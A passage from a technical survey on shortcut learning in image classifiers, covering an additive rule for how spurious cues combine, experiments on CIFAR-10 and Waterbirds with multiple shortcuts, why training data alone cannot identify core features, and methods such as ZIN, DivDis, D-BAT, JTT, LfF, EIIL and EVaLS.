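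Their formula for the spurious feature's weight shows how. If the core features $z_i$ of the training examples are at right angles to one another, it simplifies to

$$w=\frac{\sum_i s_iy_i/\|z_i\|^2}{1+\sum_i s_i^2/\|z_i\|^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the spurious feature of example $i$ and $y_i$ its target. Take four examples, one for each combination of $s=\pm1$ and $y=\pm1$, so the data are perfectly balanced. Let $\|z_i\|^2$ be 1 where $s$ and $y$ agree and 2 where they disagree. The weight is then $(1+1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12)/(1+1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=0.25$. Using the spurious feature lets the model fit the examples with weak core features more cheaply.

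Editing the data so that each example appears with both $s=1$ and $s=-1$, but the same core features and target, would remove this weight completely. A model that fitted both versions exactly would have to give $s$ a weight of zero.

Reweighting has another weakness in classification. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary training moves it towards the *max-margin* solution, which maximises the smallest margin over the training examples. Giving an example more weight doesn't change its margin, so reweighting leaves this solution unchanged. Alavi shows that the additive rule also holds for the max-margin solution, except that each cue's weight is the square of its magnitude in the input instead of a function of its reliability. On CelebA, group DRO likewise did no better than ERM until Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting the data perfectly.

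The experiments that follow remove shortcuts by editing images. They test the voting mechanism, but they can't show how much balancing by labels would reduce a large network's reliance on the same shortcuts.

### Tests on networks with known shortcuts

Alavi tested the rule on pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images. Each picture has four artificial shortcuts: a white or black patch in one corner, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut matches the animal in 95% of the 8,000 training images.

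Alavi trained five networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts. Software draws the shortcuts, so the same 2,000 animals can appear in the test with all 16 combinations of typical and atypical cues. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for a group is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.6 in Alavi's version of UrbanCars, which has 125 test images per group.

| Shortcuts covered | Average worst-group accuracy |
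|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| One | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.7% |
| Three | 6.3% |
| All four | 70.9% |

The rule predicts this late jump, because the core cue here is weak. With all four shortcuts covered, the networks classified about 73% of ordinary test images correctly. A cue that is right 73% of the time has a weight of 1.0, so any uncovered shortcut that is right 95% of the time outweighs it. Full coverage also lowered in-distribution accuracy, which was 99.2% under ERM.

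Alavi compared accuracy in individual groups before and after each possible addition to the covered set, which gives 512 comparisons. The change was statistically significant in 72.5% of them. Of the significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction, which was a fall in accuracy where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and a rise where it had disagreed.

This test is lenient because almost any account in which the network uses the shortcut would predict the same directions. The sizes of the effects are better evidence that the cues combine additively. For each image, Alavi measured how much the margin changed when one shortcut became atypical, and summed these changes to predict accuracy when several were atypical. The predictions were off by 1.0 point on average. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label and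 an uncovered one disagreed.

When a group's atypical shortcuts were all already covered, covering another shortcut lowered the group's accuracy by 8.5 points on average. This contradicts the prediction that accuracy in these groups would not change as long as the core cue is right. Most of the loss came from covering the last shortcut, which lowered accuracy by an average of 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 points in the other cases.

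This happens because the core cue is often wrong, and typical shortcuts had been correcting its errors. The first row of the worked example shows the same loss, with accuracy falling from 100% to 90% once both shortcuts are covered. The additive rule can account for this only if it includes the examples with a misleading core cue.

### Eight shortcuts with four covered

In a second experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts to the same pictures: another corner patch, a central dot, a coloured stripe and a small checkerboard. Each also matched the animal in 95% of training images. Covering only the original four had the following effects, averaged over five runs.

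| Test images | ERM | Original four covered |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Only some of the original four atypical (15 groups) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Only some of the new four atypical (15 groups) | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| All eight atypical | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A developer who tested the model on new images with the training proportions, or on the four known shortcuts, would see almost nothing wrong. But accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new shortcuts were atypical, with significant drops in 11 of the 15 groups. In the other four groups, only one new shortcut was atypical, and the three typical ones still outweighed it.

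The additive rule gives roughly the right size for this fall. Once the original four are covered, accuracy should stay near 100% in the four groups with one atypical new shortcut and fall to about zero in the five groups with three or four. The remaining six groups have two typical and two atypical new shortcuts. If the new shortcuts had equal weights, the core cue would determine the predictions in these six groups, and about 73% would be correct, for an average of 56% over all 15 groups. If the weights differed by more than the core cue could offset, the model would be right in three of the six groups and wrong in the other three, for an average of 47%.

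This result is also evidence that a network made to give up some shortcuts does not learn to rely on the core feature in general. Covering the new four shortcuts but not the original four reversed the pattern, and average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 48.6% on examples where only the original four were atypical. Worst-group accuracy improved only when all eight were covered, reaching 68.6%.

### Birds with a background and a watermark

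Waterbirds-2S is closer to ordinary photographs and has a much stronger core cue. Alavi pasted cut-out birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a half-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second shortcut. The background matches the class in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. Waterbirds-2S also corrects the labels of land birds that were mislabelled in the original Waterbirds because of a search for "tern" in the species names.

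The networks were ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Shortcut covered | Group where only the other shortcut is atypical | Accuracy in that group under ERM | After coverage | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 66.5% |
| Background | Watermark atypical | 97.3% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | Background atypical | 91.9% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
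| Both | – | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on images where only the background was atypical, even though worst-group accuracy rose by 19.3 points. Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was atypical. These losses are far smaller than on CIFAR-10, as the rule predicts for a stronger core cue.

The order of the results is also consistent with this explanation. Switching the background changed ERM's margin more than switching the watermark did (4.4 against 2.6). Covering the background gave the better worst-group accuracy because it left the weaker shortcut in place.

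Of 16 comparisons of a group before and after coverage, 12 showed a consistent change of at least one point, all in the predicted direction. The average changes in a CLIP vision transformer also went in the predicted direction. In a separate comparison of six pretrained networks, ERM's worst-group accuracy on these images ranged from 54.7% for the smallest ResNet to 85.4% for the largest CLIP model. Better features thus strengthened the core cue, but the shortcuts still caused errors.

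These experiments favour the theory in some respects. The shortcuts are designed to be independent given the label, and software can change each without changing the others. On CIFAR-10, Alavi weakened the tint and the stripes after the planned settings gave unstable results, and chose the strengths of the four extra shortcuts so that networks would use them. The work is a single-author preprint and may not have had peer review. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to formulate the claims, draft the proofs, design the experiments and interpret the results. The proofs of the two results on coverage are short enough to check by hand, but nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments.

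Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in real data. Suppose the background and the object always agree with each other in training. Together they then provide only as much evidence as one cue, a weight of 2.94, which a model might split equally between them. With a 90% core cue, the margin where both are atypical is −0.75. Randomising the object moves the full 2.94 to the background, which doubles the background's weight but leaves the margin at −0.75, so the worst group does no better.

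### When the remaining shortcut does gain weight

Khani and Liang give an example in which the weight grows because there are too few training examples to determine it. The target $y$ is twice the sum of three core features, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Two spurious features depend on the core features as $s_1=z_1-3z_2$ and $s_2=z_1-3z_3$. The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, so $s_1=s_2=1$ and $y=2$.

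The solution with the smallest squared weights divides the target equally among the three inputs that are not zero. $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ each receive a weight of 2/3. Without $s_2$, the other two must make up the difference, and each receives a weight of 1. The effect on unseen examples depends on which core feature varies:

| Core feature | True effect on the target | Predicted effect with both spurious features | Predicted effect with $s_1$ only |
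|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2$ | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| $z_3$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing $s_2$ improves predictions for examples that differ in $z_3$ and worsens them for examples that differ in $z_2$. The pattern resembles Alavi's, but the cause is different. With unlimited data, each cue's weight in the logistic model depends on that cue's own reliability. Here the cues are interchangeable on the training data, so when one is removed, the model relies more on the others.

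Khani and Liang looked for this effect in small neural networks that predict from CelebA photographs whether a person is wearing lipstick. They trained on only 1,000 images and gave the networks two spurious attributes as extra inputs, hair colour and whether the person wears earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. (The row labels in their table say "necklace", but the text and the other results show that the attribute is earrings.)

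Another measure was accuracy under the worst setting of the earrings input for each image. Removing hair colour lowered this from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 83.5%. The networks had therefore become slightly more sensitive to earrings. This effect is probably real, because the figures are averages over 50 runs.

The CIFAR-10 networks mostly behaved like the logistic model. Alavi measured each shortcut's influence as the average change in the network's score when that shortcut switched. The average influence of uncovered shortcuts was 5.27 after others had been covered, compared with 5.50 under ERM. Small differences mean little because the scale of the scores varies between runs, but the influence of uncovered shortcuts did not generally increase.

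The striped pattern was an exception. Although it was right 95% of the time, the network barely used it in one of the five ERM runs, where switching it at random changed the score by an average of only 0.08. The network relied on it only after the other three shortcuts were covered, when the change rose to 2.97.

Competition during training is a likely explanation, and research on how fast networks learn different features supports part of it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share a shortcut. They split the network's output into components, each with a number $\lambda_i$ that sets its learning speed. With squared loss and a learning rate $\eta$, the error remaining in component $i$ after training time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. Components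 tied to larger clusters have larger $\lambda_i$, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The advantage persists after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight of the component for cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. With centres of length 1 and a variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. Without any variance, both would get a weight of 1. Lim and colleagues also found that the preference for the shortcut can remain when training penalises large margins, so the max-margin tendency is not its only cause.

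Their analysis explains which cue a network learns first, but not why it would learn a neglected cue once the others are gone. With squared loss in a linear network, each component's error shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. The reasoning behind BAdd may explain the effect. With cross-entropy loss, an image that the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to further updates. While the patch, tint and border classify most images, the network has little pressure to learn the stripes, and covering those three cues restores that pressure. Lim and colleagues did not test this by removing a shortcut.

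The striped pattern also shows that a check on the original model can miss a shortcut that matters later. A developer who tested that ERM network by switching the stripes would have concluded that it did not use them. Developers have to repeat the check on the retrained model after each correction.

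## What training data alone cannot reveal about unlabelled shortcuts

Alavi could test the additive rule because the experiments specified which cue was the core feature. Training data do not contain this information. Suppose that two features, $u$ and $v$, each agree with the label $y$ in 95% of examples and are independent given $y$. Two different worlds could have produced these data:

- In World 1, $u$ is the core feature. The label follows $u$ in 95% of examples, and $v$ is a spurious attribute that follows the label in 95%.
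- In World 2, $v$ is the core feature and $u$ is the spurious attribute, with the same percentages.

In both worlds, both features agree with the label in 90.25% of examples, only $u$ agrees in 4.75%, only $v$ agrees in 4.75%, and neither agrees in 0.25%. A procedure that receives only inputs and labels cannot distinguish the two worlds. More examples would only estimate these four shares more precisely. In bird pictures, for example, $u$ could be the bird and $v$ the background, and the labels could record either species or habitat.

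The choice matters once the spurious attribute stops predicting the label. The table assumes that the attribute then agrees with the label in 50% of examples, while the core feature still agrees with the label in 95%.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training | World 1, after the change | World 2, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows $u$ | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Follows $v$ | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Picks one at random when they conflict | 95% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

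For any classifier, the accuracies in the last two columns add up to at most 145%, so no classifier can exceed 72.5% in both worlds.

Labelling only some of the spurious features does not resolve this. Suppose the data also contain a third feature $b$, which the developer knows to be spurious and has labelled. If the features are independent given the class label, balancing over $b$ leaves $u$ and $v$ as predictive as before, so the choice between them remains open.

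### The ZIN result

The two features don't have to be equally reliable. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, and either could be the core feature. The paper tests this with two datasets of coloured digits. In the first, shape is the core feature and agrees with the label in 75% of examples, while colour is spurious and agrees in 80% of one half of the data and 90% of the other. In the second, colour is the core feature and agrees in 85% of examples throughout, while shape is spurious and agrees in 80% of one half and 70% of the other. If nobody records which half an example came from, the two training distributions are the same.

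Two of the compared methods infer missing information from a first network. LfF (learning from failure) gives more weight to examples that this network gets wrong, and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses the network's predictions to split the data into artificial environments. IRM received the true halves as its environments. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

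| Method | Knows the halves | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM relied on different features in the two datasets. ERM and LfF relied mainly on colour in both, and EIIL relied on shape in both, so each of these three methods used the right feature in one dataset and the wrong one in the other.

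Lin and colleagues also prove a general version, in which the core features are the direct causes of the label. For any distribution of inputs and labels in their setting, they can construct a second causal account that produces the same distribution but in which at least one of the original spurious features is core. Alavi infers that two such accounts can differ on every group defined by atypical shortcuts, so observed data alone cannot guarantee a model's accuracy in those groups.

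ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho$ sorts examples into $K$ environments by their value of $Z$. If $\Phi$ selects the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted only to environment $k$, the objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

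$R$ is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the part of that loss from environment $k$. The term in brackets is positive if a classifier fitted to one environment does better there than the shared classifier, which indicates the selected features relate to the label differently in that environment. ZIN searches for the split with the largest penalty and for features that keep the penalty small even for that split.

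This identifies the core features under two conditions. Let $H$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once certain variables are known.

1. Once the core features are known, no split by $Z$ says anything more about the label: $H(y\mid x_{\text{core}},\rho(Z))=H(y\mid x_{\text{core}})$ for every $\rho$.
2. For every spurious feature $s$, at least one split does: $H(y\mid s)-H(y\mid s,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some $C>0$.

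For example, suppose $v$ agrees with the label in 99% of morning photographs and 91% of an equal number of afternoon ones, while $u$ agrees in 95% of both. Knowing the time of day lowers the uncertainty about the label given $v$ from 0.286 to 0.259 bits, but doesn't change the uncertainty given $u$. If the first condition holds, $v$ must be spurious.

The conditions are sufficient only under further assumptions, for instance that every feature carries information about the label that the others lack. They are necessary for ZIN, but not for every method. The proofs cover the selection of given features and linear combinations of them, so they don't guarantee success with the features a deep network learns.

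Time, location and temperature can serve as $Z$ if they have no connection with the label except through the core features. A direct cause or effect of the label cannot, because it violates the first condition. A split that may depend freely on each example's own input and label cannot serve either, which is why Lin and colleagues' guarantee excludes EIIL. The second condition is hard to meet when there are several shortcuts. If the background's link to the label changes over the day but the signature's does not, ZIN can reject the background and still keep the signature.

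Labels for other attributes sometimes work as $Z$. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to detect smiling in CelebA, with gender as an unlabelled shortcut. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with ERM, and the same with ZIN when it used labels for one other attribute. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with gender labels. The seven attributes include high cheekbones, which may partly be an effect of smiling. If so, the first condition fails and the proof does not explain this improvement.

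### Assumptions that can break the tie

A method without labels for a shortcut has to get the missing information from another source. The table lists four such sources and the assumption each one requires.

| Source of information | What has to be true | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which a network learns cues | The network learns the shortcut before the core feature, or relies on it more | Digits whose colour is the core feature |
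| Data from several environments | Each shortcut's link with the label changes between environments, and the core feature's does not | A watermark that predicts the label equally well everywhere |
| Edits that preserve the label | The edit changes the shortcut and leaves the core feature intact | A new background that covers part of the bird |
| Outside knowledge | Somebody knows what should determine the label and suspects the right cue | Chest drains before anyone had noticed them |

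Having many environments is not enough if they are alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse a linear model with normally distributed features. They use $\gamma$ to measure how much the spurious features' averages differ between environments when the core features are the same. If the link between the label and the spurious features is identical in all environments, even unlimited data cannot identify the core features. Otherwise, under further conditions, the required sample size is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed.

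In the paper's simulations with four core features among 20, the share of correctly selected features rose from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100% as $\gamma$ increased from 0.1 to 0.6. But $\gamma$ reflects the spurious feature that changes most, so it can be large because the background varies even if the signature does not. The paper also shows that finding the core features may take an impractical amount of computation even when the data are sufficient to identify them, although this result concerns specially constructed cases and rests on an unproven hardness assumption.

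### Training several classifiers that disagree

DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, are designed for ambiguous training data. They train several classifiers that all fit these data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from elsewhere, and leave the choice between them until later. In the example with $u$ and $v$, ideally one classifier would rely on $u$ and another on $v$.

DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains a network with a shared feature extractor and several classifier heads $f_i$. It minimises

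$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

$\mathcal L$ is the loss on the labelled training data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. $R$ keeps the proportions of the predicted classes near a chosen value, so that a head can't satisfy the objective by predicting the same class for every input. Lee and colleagues aim for independence because two heads that always disagree on the unlabelled data could still be using the same feature.

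The developer then picks a head, either by labelling a few of the images on which the heads disagree most or by inspecting heatmaps of the regions they use. The labelled images must come from data in which the shortcut is less reliable than in training. Among training images where $u$ and $v$ conflict, each is right half the time in both worlds, so more labels would not help tell the worlds apart. If the spurious attribute agrees with the label only half the time in the new data, the label matches the core feature in 95% of conflicts, and a single labelled conflict favours the correct world by 19 to 1.

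The usual way of choosing images to label, which is to pick those the model is least certain about, would often miss these conflicts. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which examples need labels. Picking images on which the heads disagree avoids this problem, provided the heads have learned different cues.

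Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. On CelebA with its ordinary training set, DivDis reached only 55.0%. The method also needs several functions that fit the training data well, because the heads won't differ if only one does.

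D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate models in sequence. The first, $h_1$, is an ordinary ERM model. For two classes, the second minimises

$$\mathcal L(h_2)-\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_k(y)$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to class $y$ for the unlabelled image $\tilde x$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models give different answers if each draws its answer from its own probabilities.

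Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data works in a simple case where two features both match the label perfectly in training. If the first model uses one feature and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations missing from training, the second model uses the other. They also tested images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Both parts were equally predictive in training, and the vehicle was the core feature. Accuracy rose from 50.0% with ERM to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but reached only 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs, beside the digits. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images, the second model can use that difference to disagree without learning a new cue.

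Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed how much D-BAT and DivDis depend on the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the shortcut disagrees with the correct label on every unlabelled image, because the core classifier and the shortcut classifier then always make different predictions. DivDis works best when the shortcut agrees with the label on half the images, because the two classifiers' predictions are then independent. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the data departed from these conditions, and both methods drop to chance as the shortcut approaches perfect agreement with the label.

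Lee and colleagues obtained the Waterbirds result under favourable conditions, because they used the original validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, as unlabelled data. A developer with unlabelled images from the training distribution could not expect the same result.

Diversity also doesn't guarantee that any of the classifiers is good. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of classifiers can agree pairwise on at most half of the test examples while none beats chance. D-BAT's results also depended heavily on the network. With one set of unlabelled data, it scored 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Training up to five classifiers instead of two did not close the gap between the best and second-best networks, even though the experiments counted only the best classifier in each set.

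When there are several shortcuts, two classifiers may not be enough, even in principle. One could learn the background and the other the signature. A few labelled images could then only help identify the less harmful shortcut.

### Correcting what a trained model has learned

Ghaznavi and colleagues respond to the ZIN result by saying that their method, EVaLS, aims to reduce a particular trained model's reliance on shortcuts and doesn't identify spurious attributes without extra information. The model's losses and features provide evidence of what it has learned.

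This claim is narrower than the one Lin and colleagues disproved, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, similarly distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label from those among them that a trained model relies on. Knowing that a model relies on an attribute does not show that the model should stop relying on it, because a good classifier relies on the core feature.

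Suppose a network has learned to follow $u$. Its losses are highest on images where $u$ disagrees with the label. EVaLS refits the last layer on equal numbers of high- and low-loss images, which makes $u$ less predictive and leaves $v$ as the better cue. This is the right correction in World 2, where $u$ is the shortcut. In World 1 the losses are the same but $u$ is the core feature, so EVaLS moves the network from the core feature to the shortcut $v$.

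A trained network can carry information beyond its training inputs and labels, since its architecture and any pretraining affect which cues it learns first. EVaLS is therefore compatible with the impossibility result, but only by assuming that the cue behind the low losses is the shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues' two-shortcut benchmark is a favourable test of this assumption because the core feature is an object in a CIFAR-10 photograph, while one of the shortcuts is a red or green colour, which is presumably easier to learn. A stricter test would make colour the core feature, as Lin and colleagues did with the digits. EIIL failed that test, and EVaLS uses EIIL to split the validation images when it selects a model.

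## Inferring the missing groups from a trained model's behaviour

A developer who assumes that a network's main cue is a shortcut can use the network's mistakes in place of attribute labels. A classifier that relies on the background misclassifies many waterbirds on land and few waterbirds on water. Its errors therefore mark the images where the background does not match the label, even though nobody recorded the backgrounds. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 use this idea and still serve as baselines.

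### JTT, LfF and EIIL

*Just train twice* (JTT) works as follows:

1. Train a reference model with ERM for only a few passes through the data, before it can fit the rare examples.
2. Collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

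The developer tunes $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage. If the first stage is too long, a large network fits all the training data, so $E$ is empty.

*Learning from failure* (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the recorded label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy. With $q=0.7$, an example that the network already gets right with 90% probability has a factor of 0.93, and one with 10% probability has a factor of 0.20. Easy examples therefore dominate, and the network commits to whatever cue it learned first. The second network is the one the developer keeps. It weights each example by

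$$w_i=\frac{\ell_B(i)}{\ell_B(i)+\ell_D(i)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. Examples that only the biased network finds hard get weights close to one.

*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) splits the data into two artificial environments. It takes a fixed reference model and searches for the split that most violates the condition behind IRM, which is that rescaling the model's outputs should not lower the loss in any environment. With two classes, let $m_i$ be the reference model's score in favour of the correct class, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. The loss on example $i$ changes with the scale at the rate

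$$g_i=-\frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

This is negative for correct predictions and positive for wrong ones. If $q_i$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to the first environment, EIIL in effect maximises

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i g_i\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_i(1-q_i)g_i\Big)^2.$$

The maximum puts every correct prediction in one environment and every wrong one in the other, so the ideal split is the same as JTT's. In practice the search can stop before reaching this split, because confident correct predictions have values of $g_i$ near zero and may stay wherever the search first placed them. Another method, such as group DRO, then trains on the inferred environments.

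### Errors of a model with two shortcuts

The earlier example has 10,000 images and two independent shortcuts, $b$ and $c$, each of which agrees with the label in 95% of images. The table gives JTT's error set for three possible reference models, and the weight $\lambda$ that would make $b$ uninformative.

| Cues the reference model uses | Errors | Weight needed | Result in the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
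| $b$ only | 500 | 19 | $b$ agrees with the label in 50%, $c$ still in 95% |
| Majority vote of $b$, $c$ and a core cue that is always right | 25 | 361 | $b$ and $c$ each agree in 50% |
| Majority vote of $b$, $c$ and a core cue that is right 90% of the time | 120 | 361 | $b$ and $c$ each agree in 50%, the core cue in only 32% |

In the first case, JTT does what a developer with labels for $b$ would do, and $c$ remains as predictive as before. In the second case, JTT removes both shortcuts, but the correction depends on 25 images in 10,000. In the third case, the core cue is wrong in 81% of the errors. Upweighting those errors enough to remove the shortcuts would teach the new network to predict the opposite of what the core cue indicates.

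### Which shortcut the errors reveal on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues tracked what an ERM network learned in its first epochs of training on UrbanCars. They compared its predictions on the balanced validation set with the labels for each cue. If the network did not use a cue, its predictions would match that cue's labels half the time.

| Cue | Match after one pass | Match after two passes |
|---|---|---|
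| Background | 82.6% | about 71% |
| Co-occurring object | 60.6% | about 71% |
| Car's body type | 55.2% | 63.4% |

After one pass, the network mostly follows the background, so its errors reveal that shortcut. After two passes, it relies on the object as much as the background. (The text gives 71.8% for the object at this point, but the plot shows no value above 71.2%.) The next table shows how this shift changes the results of methods that use the errors.

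| Method | Passes for the reference model | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| JTT | 2 | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 2 | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| LfF | – | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |

After one pass, EIIL's background and object gaps were almost the same as those of group DRO with background labels (4.2 and 26.9 points). After two passes, the background gap widened instead of the object gap, and the pattern resembled that of group DRO with object labels. Choosing when to stop therefore has much the same effect as choosing which attribute to label, except that the developer doesn't know which attribute they have chosen.

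In the table, JTT's object gap after one pass is only 2.1 points larger than ERM's, a difference that could be chance because it is based on about 125 test images. EIIL's increase of 13.5 points is too large to be chance. All five versions had a smaller joint gap than ERM, so they helped on images where both cues mislead. On the whole balanced test set, JTT after one pass classified 80.8% of images correctly (calculated from these figures), compared with 74.1% for ERM.

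These results favour the methods, because Li and colleagues selected every model using labels for both shortcuts. Another method, DebiAN, trains the reference model jointly with the main one, which removes the need to choose a stopping time. But its three gaps were all within a point of ERM's.

The problem also appeared on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer. With EIIL, the drop in accuracy when a watermark was added grew from 25.4 to 33.5 points, and the background gap grew from 5.2 to 6.4. The changes for JTT and LfF were mostly within a point, although the watermark improved recognition of cartons more with LfF than with ERM.

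A model's errors are even less useful for inferring groups when there are more shortcuts. On the cat and dog pictures with four artificial shortcuts, Alavi got a worst-group accuracy of 0.2% with JTT. With labels for all four shortcuts, group DRO reached 34.4% and last-layer retraining reached 43.6%. The core cue is weak in this dataset and the hardest groups are nearly empty, so it resembles the third case in the table of error sets.

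### How EVaLS selects examples and models

EVaLS, the method of Ghaznavi and colleagues, starts from a finished ERM network, so it has no early stopping time to choose. It also does without group labels in model selection. It needs a held-out set with class labels and has five steps:

1. Split the held-out set at random into two parts.
2. In each class of the first part, find the $k$ examples on which the ERM network has the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest.
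3. Keep the network's features fixed and fit a new last layer on these $2k$ examples per class.
4. Use EIIL to split each class of the second part into two environments.
5. Repeat the refit with other values of $k$ and other penalties on large weights, and keep the version with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

High-loss examples should come mostly from the minority group, where the shortcut leads to wrong predictions, and low-loss examples from the majority. A variant, EVaLS-GL, uses true group labels in the last step.

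Ghaznavi and colleagues derive when such a selection can be balanced. Take one class in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples belongs to the minority group. Let $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\text{maj}}$ be the cumulative distributions of the network's score for the correct class in the two groups, so low scores mean high losses. If the method keeps scores below a cutoff $\alpha$ and above a cutoff $\beta$, the two groups are equally common when

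$$\varepsilon F_{\min}(\alpha)-(1-\varepsilon)F_{\text{maj}}(\alpha)=(1-\varepsilon)\big[1-F_{\text{maj}}(\beta)\big]-\varepsilon\big[1-F_{\min}(\beta)\big].$$

The left side is the minority's surplus among the high-loss examples, and the right side is the majority's surplus among the low-loss ones. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, suitable cutoffs always exist when the minority's scores vary at least as much as the majority's. When they vary less, the minority must not be too rare:

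$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)}-\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the scores. A second condition, which has no simple form, must also hold. With standard deviations of 1 for the minority and 2 for the majority, the minority must make up at least 10% of the class if the means are 3 apart, but only 3.4% if they are 4 apart. When the model relies strongly on the shortcut, the means move further apart, which makes the groups easier to balance.

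On Waterbirds and CelebA, the minority's scores did vary more, although for one Waterbirds class the standard deviations were almost equal (6.31 and 6.23). But EVaLS may not find suitable cutoffs even when they exist, because it takes the same number of examples, $k$, from each end. Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, of which the 50 with the highest losses are the minority. The minority makes up half of the selection when $k=50$ but only 12.5% when $k=200$.

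The analysis also assumes only one minority group per class. With two independent 95% shortcuts, about 98 of 1,000 examples have at least one atypical cue, and 50 of those have an atypical $c$. Even if EVaLS selected all 98, along with the 98 lowest-loss examples, $b$ and $c$ would each agree with the label in about 74% of the selection, so both shortcuts would be weaker but still informative. If the ERM network's losses depended only on $b$, $c$ would still agree with the label in 95% of the selection.

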